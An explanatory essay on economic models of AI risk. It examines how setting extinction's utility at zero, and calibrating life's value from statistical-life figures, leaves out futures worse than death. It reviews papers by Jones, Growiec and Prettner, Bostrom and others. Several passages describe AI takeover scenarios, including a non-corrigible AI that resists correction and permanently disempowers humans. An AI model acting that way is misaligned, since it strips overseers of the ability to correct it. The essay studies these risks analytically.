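# Outcomes worse than death in economic models of AI risk

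## What does it mean to give death a utility of zero?

Economic models of AI risk weigh the possible benefits of advanced AI, mostly faster growth and longer lives, against some chance that it kills everyone. They assign a number to each outcome and calculate what chance of extinction the benefits could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), finds that the answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. All of the paper's answers use a welfare scale on which death is zero. Gambles in which nobody dies help explain what that zero implies.

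Expected utility is the standard way to value a gamble. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the person prefers. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and the best option is the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Suppose someone gives $100, $200 and $300 utilities of 10, 14 and 17, so that the third $100 adds less utility than the second. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.3 × 17 = 12.9. If $150 has a utility of 12, this person prefers the lottery to getting $150 for certain, but prefers a certain $200 to the lottery.

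Subtracting 15 from every utility lowers the lottery to −2.1, the certain $150 to −3 and the certain $200 to −1. All three values are now negative, but nobody is worse off and the ranking is the same. Because probabilities add up to one, every option, risky or certain, moves down by the same amount. Multiplying every utility by ten would also leave the ranking unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility scales to temperature scales, where the zero and the unit are chosen by convention. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 9/5 and add 32. This preserves comparisons between temperature differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, but "twice as warm" means nothing on either scale. Economists call the free choice of zero and unit a normalization, and by itself it changes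 no decision.

### Why the level matters once people can die

Much of economics can ignore how high the utility of being alive is. If everyone survives under every policy, adding a constant to the utility of living changes the utility of every option equally, so it doesn't affect which option is best. Only the utility added by an extra dollar matters. But when someone might die, the constant matters too, because they have to compare a year alive with no year at all, and the constant is added only to the year alive.

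Suppose a person's present life has a utility of 10 and death has a utility of zero. A gamble offers a 90% chance of a better life, worth 12, and a 10% chance of death. Its expected utility is 10.8, so the person accepts. Adding 20 to all three outcomes, including death, changes only the normalization. The gamble is then worth 30.8 and the present life 30, so the person still accepts. But if 20 is added only to the two outcomes in which the person lives, and death stays at zero, the person refuses the gamble because it is worth 28.8 and the present life is worth 30.

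That last change makes life much better compared with death, which is a claim about the world and not a relabelling. The highest risk of death worth accepting is what the person stands to gain divided by the difference in utility between the better life and death. It falls from 2/12, about 17%, to 2/32, about 6%.

Jones calls zero for death "a free normalization", and adds that with death at zero, life needs a positive utility if anyone is to prefer it. The utility function that most macroeconomists use does not guarantee that. It has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), and it turns a person's yearly consumption c into flow utility u(c), or welfare per person per year:

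u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. "Constant relative" means that a person with this function would give up the same share of their consumption, whether rich or poor, to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower their consumption by a tenth.

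The constant ū ("u-bar") allows life to have a higher utility than death, which is set at zero. Without ū, a γ of 2 gives a utility of −1/c, which rises toward zero as consumption c grows but never reaches it, so even the richest life would be worse than death. Adding ū raises utility by the same amount at every level of consumption. For any γ above 1, ū is also a ceiling, because the other term is always negative and flow utility only approaches ū as consumption grows without limit. Log utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling.

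Subtracting ū from both utilities, so that living has a utility of −1/c and death has a utility of −ū, would leave every decision unchanged. Setting death at zero is therefore arbitrary, but someone still has to estimate the difference in utility between living and dying.

### What a year of life is worth

Nobody can observe utility directly, but people often trade money against small risks of dying, for instance when they buy smoke detectors or pay extra for safety features in a car. Economists summarize these trades as the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, explains it with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death in the group, so the value of a statistical life is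 $10 million. This figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Jones starts from the same round figure. A 40-year-old who might live another 40 years and whose statistical life is worth $10 million has an implied value of about $250,000 for each year. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year in this calculation, so a year of life is worth a little over six years of consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. In symbols, the value of a year of life is

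v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the slope of the utility curve, the utility of one more dollar. Dividing u(c) by the slope converts utility into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses those dollars as years of the person's own consumption. The result can be well above 1 because the slope prices everything at the value of the last dollar, while a year of life also includes the first dollars, which buy food and shelter and are worth far more.

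This ratio determines ū. If average US consumption today is set to 1, then v(1) = ū + 1/(1−γ) for any γ other than 1, and v(1) = ū for log utility. Setting v(1) to 6 therefore gives ū = 6 − 1/(1−γ), or ū = 6 for log utility.

| γ | ū | Flow utility today | Highest possible flow utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 | 6 | no limit |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2, the average American has six-sevenths of the maximum welfare that consumption could provide. Unlimited consumption would raise their welfare from 6 to 7, while death would reduce it to 0.

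The 6 depends on the dollar value placed on a statistical life, and official figures have changed a good deal. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and real incomes, now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Inflation alone doesn't change the ratio, since it raises consumption in dollars by the same proportion. Disagreement between studies matters more. The EPA's first economic guidance, from 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars.

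A model of AI risk may also apply the same valuation to a 1-in-10 chance that everyone dies, although the risks that EPA rules reduce only go up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. The estimate fixes the height of the curve only at average US consumption. Welfare at every other level of consumption, including that of people with almost nothing, comes from the formula alone.

### Extinction, and what could lie below it

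Jones extends utility from one person to humanity by adding up u(c) over everyone alive and all future years, with later years discounted. If everyone dies, every later term in the sum is zero, so extinction also has a utility of zero.

The future can also go irreversibly wrong without extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this wider category its usual name, existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) defines an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will survive but permanently lose most of its potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself. Besides extinction, Bostrom's classification includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops mature technology, and flawed realization, in which it develops the technology but ends up in an irreversibly dismal state.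 In a fourth class, humanity develops the technology and the future starts well, but it later falls into permanent ruin. Bostrom remarks that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. The paper also allows that an existential catastrophe could be good if it prevented a worse one, so existential catastrophes are not all equally bad.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of that expected value, and Greaves would accept 50% or 90% as the threshold. Because the definition uses a difference in value, it needs no special zero point, just as measuring a rise in temperature doesn't.

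Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and humanity's future has an expected value of 100. A world stuck forever at 5 has lost 95% of that value, which makes it an existential catastrophe at either threshold, but it is still a little better than extinction. A world stuck at −50 has lost 150% and is a worse-than-death outcome, meaning a future whose welfare is below that of extinction on the scale in use. Greaves cautions that not everyone thinks extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. Ethical views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may rank extinction above many futures that others would welcome. Where a given future falls relative to zero is therefore partly a moral judgement.

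The related term s-risk, short for suffering risk, is based on the scale of suffering, and an s-risk is not always worse than extinction. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks in terms of "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", usually meaning far more than has occurred on Earth so far. A civilization spread over many star systems could contain more suffering than all of history and still have a utility far above zero, if happiness can offset suffering. A few million people in permanent agony would have a utility below zero without being an s-risk. Some existential catastrophes are neither s-risks nor worse than extinction. The Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* gives the example of an AI that keeps humans as pets, which stunts their future but causes no immense suffering.

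One possible outcome worse than death is lasting mass suffering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a future in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions because that is efficient. This assumes that such minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. Nobody would need to be cruel for this to happen, and DiGiovanni offers factory farming as a precedent for suffering as a side effect. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

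The other is servitude with no way out. Greaves imagines a totalitarian dictatorship that takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. People organize a resistance and expect to win within their lifetimes, but only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. Whether this is worse than extinction depends on how grim life is. Greaves describes a similar case as one of "very low-welfare conditions", and very low welfare can still be above zero. If the typical life under the regime is one that a person would rather not live at all, and the regime prevents escape by death, total welfare goes below zero and stays there. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives genocide and the permanent enslavement of a people as examples of the same grade of disaster, which is a reasonable way to sort risks but leaves open which of the two is worse.

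Giving extinction a utility of zero is a normalization. If a model also has no outcomes that score below extinction, it rests on an assumption about which futures are possible or how bad they can be. The question is how the level of extinction risk that is acceptable in these models would change if AI could lead to futures worse than extinction, and whether there is a good reason to assume it could not.

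## How do the main models of AI growth and risk treat extinction?

Jones builds two models. In the first, society chooses how many years to run a productive but dangerous AI, and in the second it takes a single gamble. In both, either people survive and consume more, or everybody dies and utility is zero. Later papers treat the risk quite differently, for example by letting it build up slowly or letting society spend money to reduce it, but the worst possible outcome has stayed much the same.

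### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for T years, and in each of those years it has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so humanity either dies out immediately or consumes the higher amount forever. An imaginary planner chooses T to maximize total expected welfare.

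The probability of surviving T years is e^(−δT), and consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

where N is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the rate at which the planner discounts later years. N and ρ only scale the total up or down, so they have no effect on the best T. You might expect a second term for the case in which everyone dies. That term is the probability of extinction times the utility of extinction, and it disappears because the utility is zero.

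One more year of AI raises consumption by a share g, which raises utility by a share g/v(c), where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The same year also takes away a share δ of expected welfare, because δ is the chance of losing everything. The planner continues while the first share is larger and stops when the two are equal:

v(c) = g/δ

Jones sets the growth rate g at 10%, about five times the long-run US rate. He tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, and admits that both are "completely made up".

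At an extinction risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 years of consumption to 10. How long that takes depends on γ. With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption is 57% higher. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, and the chance is 2%.

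If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Doubling the made-up annual risk therefore cuts the total extinction risk the planner accepts from 33% to zero.

The planner gains little from these gambles on average. With log utility, survivors get a flow utility of 10 instead of 6, but the chance of surviving is only 67%, so expected utility rises from 6 to 6.7. With γ = 2, it rises from 6 to about 6.08. The case for accepting a one-in-three risk therefore depends on the bad outcome having a value of zero, not less.

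### A single gamble

In the second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI. The risk δ is now a one-time probability that everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, consumption grows faster from then on, and people may also live longer.

Call total expected welfare V0 without advanced AI, and V1 with advanced AI that goes well. Adopting AI is worth (1 − δ) × V1 + δ × 0, so the planner adopts it if (1 − δ) × V1 is greater than V0. That is true for any δ below

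δ* = 1 − V0/V1

which is the extinction cutoff.

Jones compares growth of 2% a year without AI to 10% with it. In both cases 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years, and the planner discounts the future by another 1% a year, so the total discount rate is 2%. With γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c. The constant 7 has a discounted value of 7/0.02 = 350. The 1/c term shrinks as consumption grows, and its discounted value is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it. Subtracting these from 350 gives V0 = 325 without AI and V1 = 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

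Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite on the first day. This removes the 1/c terms, but V1 only rises to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%. Longer lives raise the cutoff much more. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and the total discount rate drops to 1.5%. With 10% growth, V1 is then 458 and the cutoff is 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
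|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, more consumption adds little welfare because people already have nearly as much as consumption can give them. An extra year of life, however, adds nearly the maximum welfare a year can provide. Jones illustrates this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives equally long, and utility never changes. In that world, doubling the lifespan doubles total welfare, which would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%.

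Placing more weight on the future can raise or lower the cutoff, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. Jones lowers the planner's discount rate so that the total rate, including mortality, is 0.55% a year at today's mortality instead of 2%. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the total discount rate drops to 0.05%, the future with AI becomes far more valuable, and the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

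V0 and V1 are both measured relative to extinction, so Jones's "free normalization" of extinction to zero does not affect the cutoff. But the term δ × 0 also has to represent every bad outcome. Jones warns in the introduction that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated" by machines smarter than they are, and the model includes only annihilation.

### How poor is as bad as dead?

Consumption in Jones's models starts at today's American average and only rises, but the utility function also covers lower levels. With γ = 2, utility is zero at a seventh of that average, about $5,700 a year, and negative below it. Taken literally, this means anyone poorer would be better off dead, which can't be right, since billions of people live on less and want to go on living. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that v(c) arguably shouldn't even fall below 1, because a year of life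 includes that year's consumption. These problems don't affect Jones's cutoffs, because nobody in the models ever gets that poor.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, close off that part of the curve. Their flow utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ)

where θ (theta) has the same role as γ. This is zero when C is 1 and negative when C is lower, so they require C to be at least 1. They interpret 1 as the minimum that keeps a person alive. Anyone who falls below it dies, and death also has a utility of zero. They call non-negative utility "essential" because of that zero. The worst life in the model is therefore exactly as good as death, and every other life is better.

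*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same function and also sets death at zero, but it lets C fall below 1. If γ is at least 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The scale therefore extends below death, but the planner never chooses an outcome there. The planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, and a footnote rules out giving up all of it because the disutility would be infinite. The planner can avoid policies that lead to extreme poverty, while a catastrophe, which nobody chooses, always has a value of zero.

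The two papers also differ greatly in how far they place present consumption above the level that is as bad as death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set present consumption so that a year of life today is worth about 4 years of consumption, close to published estimates. With a γ of 1.5, this puts present consumption at about 9 times the level that is as bad as death. Growiec and Prettner start from "today's consumption level", and their cutoffs for θ = 1, 1.5 and 2 all imply that it is about 47,000 times that level. This figure looks like American consumption per person in dollars, with the level that is as bad as death set at one dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption.

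With θ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year under AI, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and discussion give 0.28%.) If only starting consumption changes, from 47,000 times the minimum to 9 times, the same formula gives about 21%. The very low cutoff therefore comes largely from setting utility to zero at almost no consumption, which makes ordinary life look vastly better than death, and not from any outcome being worse than death.

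With log utility, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff in the same setting is 45%. They prefer a θ above 1 because most estimates of people's risk aversion are in that range, but they warn that nobody knows whether an individual's attitude to risky consumption is much of a guide to how humanity should treat existential risk.

### What counts as doom

The term p(doom) usually means someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, often by the end of this century. Growiec and Prettner break it into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives with probability p1. It takes over the most important decisions, leaving humans unable to interfere, with probability p2. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p3. If they don't, it may still be non-corrigible, meaning that it resists correction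 when its goals turn out to be flawed, and this has probability p4. Doom can happen in two ways, so

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If every step has a probability of one half, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", which is wider than Jones's event. They explain that a non-corrigible AI would lead to extinction "or at least to permanent human disempowerment". Once they calculate welfare, the difference disappears. If the AI that takes over has bad goals with probability p3, expected welfare is

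p3 × 0 + (1 − p3) × W

where W is welfare if the AI is well aligned and stays that way. The first term is zero because they assume that a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. A disempowered humanity that lives comfortably would be worth more than zero, so for that case the zero is too pessimistic. If people instead live in misery and can't escape, it is too optimistic.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which an AI takeover can go wrong for humans, most of which lead to extinction. The AI may not care about humans at all, or it may pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. In another, the side effects of rapid growth build up, including "physical or mental suffering from living in a dystopian world" under AI rule. The model represents all of these side effects with a single extinction hazard, a probability of dying out that rises as the economy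 grows. More suffering can therefore raise the chance that humanity's welfare drops to zero, but it can't make a year of survival any worse, because the utility of that year depends only on consumption, which is growing quickly.

This hazard still makes the planner very cautious. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with θ = 1.5 never adopts AI. If extinction is certain but delayed, the same planner accepts AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away, assuming 30% growth. Even with log utility, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up about 87% of consumption every year, forever. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, and a worse-than-death outcome would presumably strengthen that conclusion. But they assume away such outcomes when they say that immediate and certain extinction presents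 no dilemma because "humankind is always better off alive".

Negative utility is mentioned once, in the fifth failure, where an AI stops working. One possible reason is that it expects negative utility in the future and switches itself off. People then have to rebuild an economy they no longer understand. The calculations don't include a future bad enough to make switching off the right choice.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also widen the definition of catastrophe without adding a level of welfare lower than extinction's. They define existential risk as the risk of human extinction or "an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". In conference slides with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone as one that permanently sets global welfare to about zero. This definition would cover a dictatorship in which life is barely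 worth living, but not one in which most people would rather be dead, because that would destroy more welfare than extinction does.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard of catastrophe rises with the level of technology, but a richer society is also willing to give up more consumption for safety. When γ is above 1, the hazard first rises and later falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. In their example, this chance is about 65% from today. Jumping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would spend less time at dangerous levels of technology. In the newest version of the paper (December 2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may well be high.

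The model has a single hazard rate, and in a catastrophe the planner loses exactly the full expected value of civilization. That is a reasonable way to treat extinction, but it doesn't show whether faster growth also reduces the risk of a permanent tyranny. Wealth might make societies more willing to pay for protection against tyranny too, or the technology that comes with it might make tyranny easier. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge a related gap. Their scenarios cover takeovers by AI but not deliberate misuse by people, so their p(doom) excludes a dictator whose AI obeys every order, however bad life becomes.

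### Models that give death no utility

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is mainly concerned with misuse. In its model, many sectors can replace an old technology with a more productive one that might turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, so gradual adoption is best. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the new technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

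Damage in this model can exceed everything the technology produces. The *Online Appendix* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a formula for the largest damage at which a sector should still adopt the technology. When a lasting disaster is unlikely enough, that limit is higher than the value of the sector's output, so the planner may knowingly accept a small chance that the sector does more harm than good. Jones's models don't have this kind of negative outcome.

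But zero has a different meaning in this formula, which compares the output of two technologies, net of damage, and doesn't include death. A sector with negative net output makes society worse off than it would have been without that sector. This is a much weaker condition than people preferring death to life. To use the model for worse-than-death outcomes, someone would have to decide how much damage is as bad as extinction.

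Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, avoids the problem by not assigning a utility to catastrophe. The paper is about a regulator who wants to promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that AI development will not fall more than a certain number of months behind. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody knows.

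Gan examines a policy under which a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because computing power keeps growing during the delay, that path needs a smaller share of it, which leaves more for safety research. In Gan's example, a lab at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The policy lowers this to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work as intended, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

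Gan reports the 8% and the 13% without converting one into the other, so comparing the two policies requires no assumption about how bad a catastrophe is. But the model can't be used to determine which ceiling the regulator should choose. Gan's ceiling is close to the 1% per company per month suggested as an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that proposes ways to slow down AI development. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could be far worse than extinction would want a lower ceiling, and could use the model to calculate what would be given up by lowering it.

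Gan defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This includes extinction and a future in which an AI keeps people alive in terrible conditions, but not a regime in which some humans keep control of the AI and use it against everyone else.

### Counting years of life

Jones found that longer lives can justify much more risk than higher consumption can. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. The paper looks at the interests of people who are alive today and mostly leaves future generations aside. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy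 as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom then adds quality of life. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better for x below

1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The limit rises to 98.6% if life after superintelligence is twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. If the medical gains are modest, with 60 years of remaining life instead of 1,400, the limit is 33% at equal quality and 67% if life is twice as good.

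Discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to about 44% with equal quality, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. Bostrom also lets utility rise slightly less than proportionally with years of life. His curvature is 0.26, while Jones mostly uses 2 or 3 for consumption. A 1,400-year life can therefore be many times better than a 40-year life, whereas in Jones's model with γ = 2, no amount of consumption can raise an average American's flow utility by more than a sixth.

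Most of Bostrom's paper is about timing. If safety research makes AI less dangerous every year, waiting can help, but people die in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 8 months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. Bostrom concludes that for many settings it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

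In this model, people killed by the launch have zero years left. A life can't have fewer than zero years, so survival could be worse than death only if its quality were negative, and Bostrom specifies that both quality weights are positive. Every additional year of life after the launch therefore counts in favour of launching, whoever is in power. If q1, the quality weight for life after the launch, could be negative, living another 1,400 years would make the outcome worse, since people would have to endure it for 35 times as long as a normal remaining life.

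In the paper, Bostrom raises permanent tyranny and the concentration of power as ways a pause could backfire. For example, governments could build a strong apparatus of control to enforce the pause, making the future more totalitarian, or a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, which might make AI-assisted coups more likely. These are serious concerns about a pause, but a launch could also end in a coup or a dictatorship, and the model counts any launch that doesn't kill everyone as a success.

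### The missing fourth possibility

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares three possibilities: people live and die as they do now, AI gives everyone a very long life, or AI kills everyone. A commenter on the forum version argued that there is a fourth, in which AI makes things much worse than killing everyone, for example by trapping large numbers of people in servitude. The commenter thought this was a typical result of almost getting alignment right, and worried most about an AI that faithfully serves a few powerful people, who then rule over everyone else forever.

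Others doubted that this would happen. One reply was that servitude has usually had an economic purpose, which disappears once machines do every job better than humans. Rulers who are merely selfish might then give everyone else a comfortable life because it costs them almost nothing. One participant imagined a dictator whose subjects live in luxury and whose minds have been altered to make them grateful, and thought this might still be better than a world with ordinary death and suffering. The first commenter answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that we have no reason to expect their kinder impulses to determine how most people live. When asked for specifics, the commenter suggested staged wars, selective breeding and trade in people, but admitted having no particular scenario in mind.

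Neither side offered much evidence beyond general impressions of history and human nature, so the exchange doesn't establish that such futures are typical, but the objection doesn't require that. Bostrom's limit on the acceptable chance of failure is as high as 97% because the worst failure in his model takes 40 years of life from each person. A much worse outcome could matter even if it were unlikely, and the model has no way to include it.

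Another commenter took s-risks to be "arcane" and thought Bostrom had left them out on purpose. The paper sets arcane considerations aside and deals only with "mundane" ones, which most educated people would understand and not find outlandish. Bostrom's list of arcane subjects includes the simulation hypothesis, aliens, theology, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. It doesn't mention s-risks, but it ends with "and whatnot", so it isn't meant to be complete.

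The interpretation fits some worse-than-death outcomes better than others. Trillions of suffering artificial minds would fall under the category of digital minds with moral status, and they would also be outside the scope of a paper about people alive now. A dictatorship that AI makes permanent is much harder to call arcane, because it would happen to existing people and nobody needs unusual philosophy to understand it. The same commenter conceded that s-risks could count as mundane if framed as the possibility that your political enemies win forever, and added that AI companies and governments already think about competition between the United States and China in those terms. Bostrom's note at the top of the forum version says that choosing the best timeline, all things considered, would require weighing other important factors, but it doesn't list them.

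## Which assumption shuts out outcomes worse than death?

When a model of AI risk has no outcome below death, it is tempting to blame the zero that death receives. But a modeller makes four decisions that are easy to run together, and choosing the zero is the harmless one:

- Death gets a utility of zero. This is a normalization and changes no decision.
- The modeller estimates how far ordinary life is above death, usually from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying.
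- Death stands for everything that could go irreversibly wrong.
- Consumption stays high enough for the utility of being alive to remain positive.

Apart from the choice of zero, these assumptions are claims about the world, and each could be wrong on its own. Treating every catastrophe as death does the most to exclude worse outcomes. The rule about consumption also keeps utility from going negative, but dropping it would only add outcomes with extreme poverty, and a future can be worse than death even if people aren't poor.

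### What the zero can stand for

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, begins without any zero. Death has a utility of M, which can be any number, and a person who survives has a utility of a(c), which depends on consumption. If the chance of surviving is p, expected utility is

p × a(c) + (1 − p) × M

Rosen then subtracts M from the utility of both states. Death now has a utility of zero, and expected utility becomes p × u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M is the difference in utility between living and dying. Subtracting the same M from every state doesn't change how the states compare. If there were also a state of permanent misery with utility m, its new utility would be m − M, which is negative if misery is worse than death. Setting death at zero therefore doesn't rule out outcomes worse than death or change how much worse they are.

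Jones's single gamble has no such extra state. If society adopts AI, it gets either V1 or a catastrophe worth zero, and the extinction cutoff is 1 − V0/V1. Nothing in that formula is specific to death, so you could replace Jones's "every human dies" with "an AI tortures everyone forever" and keep the same algebra, with zero now marking torture. A defender of the model could argue that it already covers any catastrophe, however bad.

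This is true of the formula but not of the numbers Jones puts into it. If zero marks torture, V0 and V1 also have to be measured from torture, which makes both higher. Jones bases V0 and V1 on a flow utility of 6 for the average American, which comes from what people pay to lower their risk of dying. It measures only how much better life is than death.

Suppose the catastrophe leaves everyone permanently at a flow utility of −6 a year, as far below death as the average American is above it, with the same population and discounting as before. Measured from that level, the average American's flow utility is 12. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, V0 rises from 325 to 625 and V1 from 341.7 to 641.7. The gain from AI is still 16.7, but the potential loss almost doubles, so the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.6%.

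The calibration is therefore what ties the zero to death. Making the zero mean something worse would require an estimate of a different gap, which the usual data don't provide. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) draws on estimates of the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs, but no labour market sets a wage for a 1-in-10,000 risk of permanent misery.

Relabelling works less well if catastrophes aren't all equally bad. A single number can represent extinction, torture, or their probability-weighted average, but zero can't represent both extinction and torture unless they are equally bad. Growiec and Prettner's model has this problem because its zero has to cover both extinction and permanent disempowerment. Jones's zero covers only extinction, so his cutoff works for the question he asks, but it is a guide to AI risk as a whole only if the chance of anything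 worse is negligible.

### Where the formula goes below zero anyway

The utility function itself can produce negative numbers. With γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c, which falls to zero at a seventh of the American average of $40,000, or about $5,700 a year. For any γ above 1, the crossing point is at

c = [ū × (γ − 1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

and for log utility it is at e^(−ū).

| γ | Flow utility | Life is as bad as death at | A year of life is worth one year's consumption at |
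|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 + log c | $99 a year | $270 a year |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | $5,700 a year | $11,400 a year |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | $11,100 a year | $19,200 a year |

The last column shows where the value of a year of life, v(c), drops to 1. Rosen argues that a year of life includes that year's consumption. By that argument, the formula already has a problem at this point, well before utility reaches zero.

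The calibration gives all three curves the same height and slope at $40,000, so they differ only in how sharply they bend. A higher γ makes the curve flatter above $40,000 and steeper below it, so utility reaches zero at a higher level of consumption. The $99 and $11,100 figures come from the same evidence about Americans, extrapolated to lower consumption with different values of γ.

Growiec and Prettner's minimum for consumption excludes the negative part of the utility curve, and nobody in Jones's models is poor enough to reach that part. The negative part matters when someone applies the function to the real world.

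### A finding about poverty, or a fault in the function?

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Welfare across Countries and Time*, compare living standards using household surveys, most of them from the 2000s. They put consumption per person at about 7% of the American level in China and Indonesia, 5% in India and a little over 1% in Malawi. With γ = 2 and Jones's calibration, someone with average consumption in any of these countries would have been better off dead. With γ = 3, this would also have been true in Brazil and South Africa.

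The model gives even worse results for people in the past. Jones estimates that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most of humanity did throughout history. At a fiftieth of American consumption, a γ of 2 gives a flow utility of 7 − 50 = −43, about seven times as far below death as an American life is above it. With γ = 3, it is about −1,240. These utilities imply that most people who ever lived would have been better off dead.

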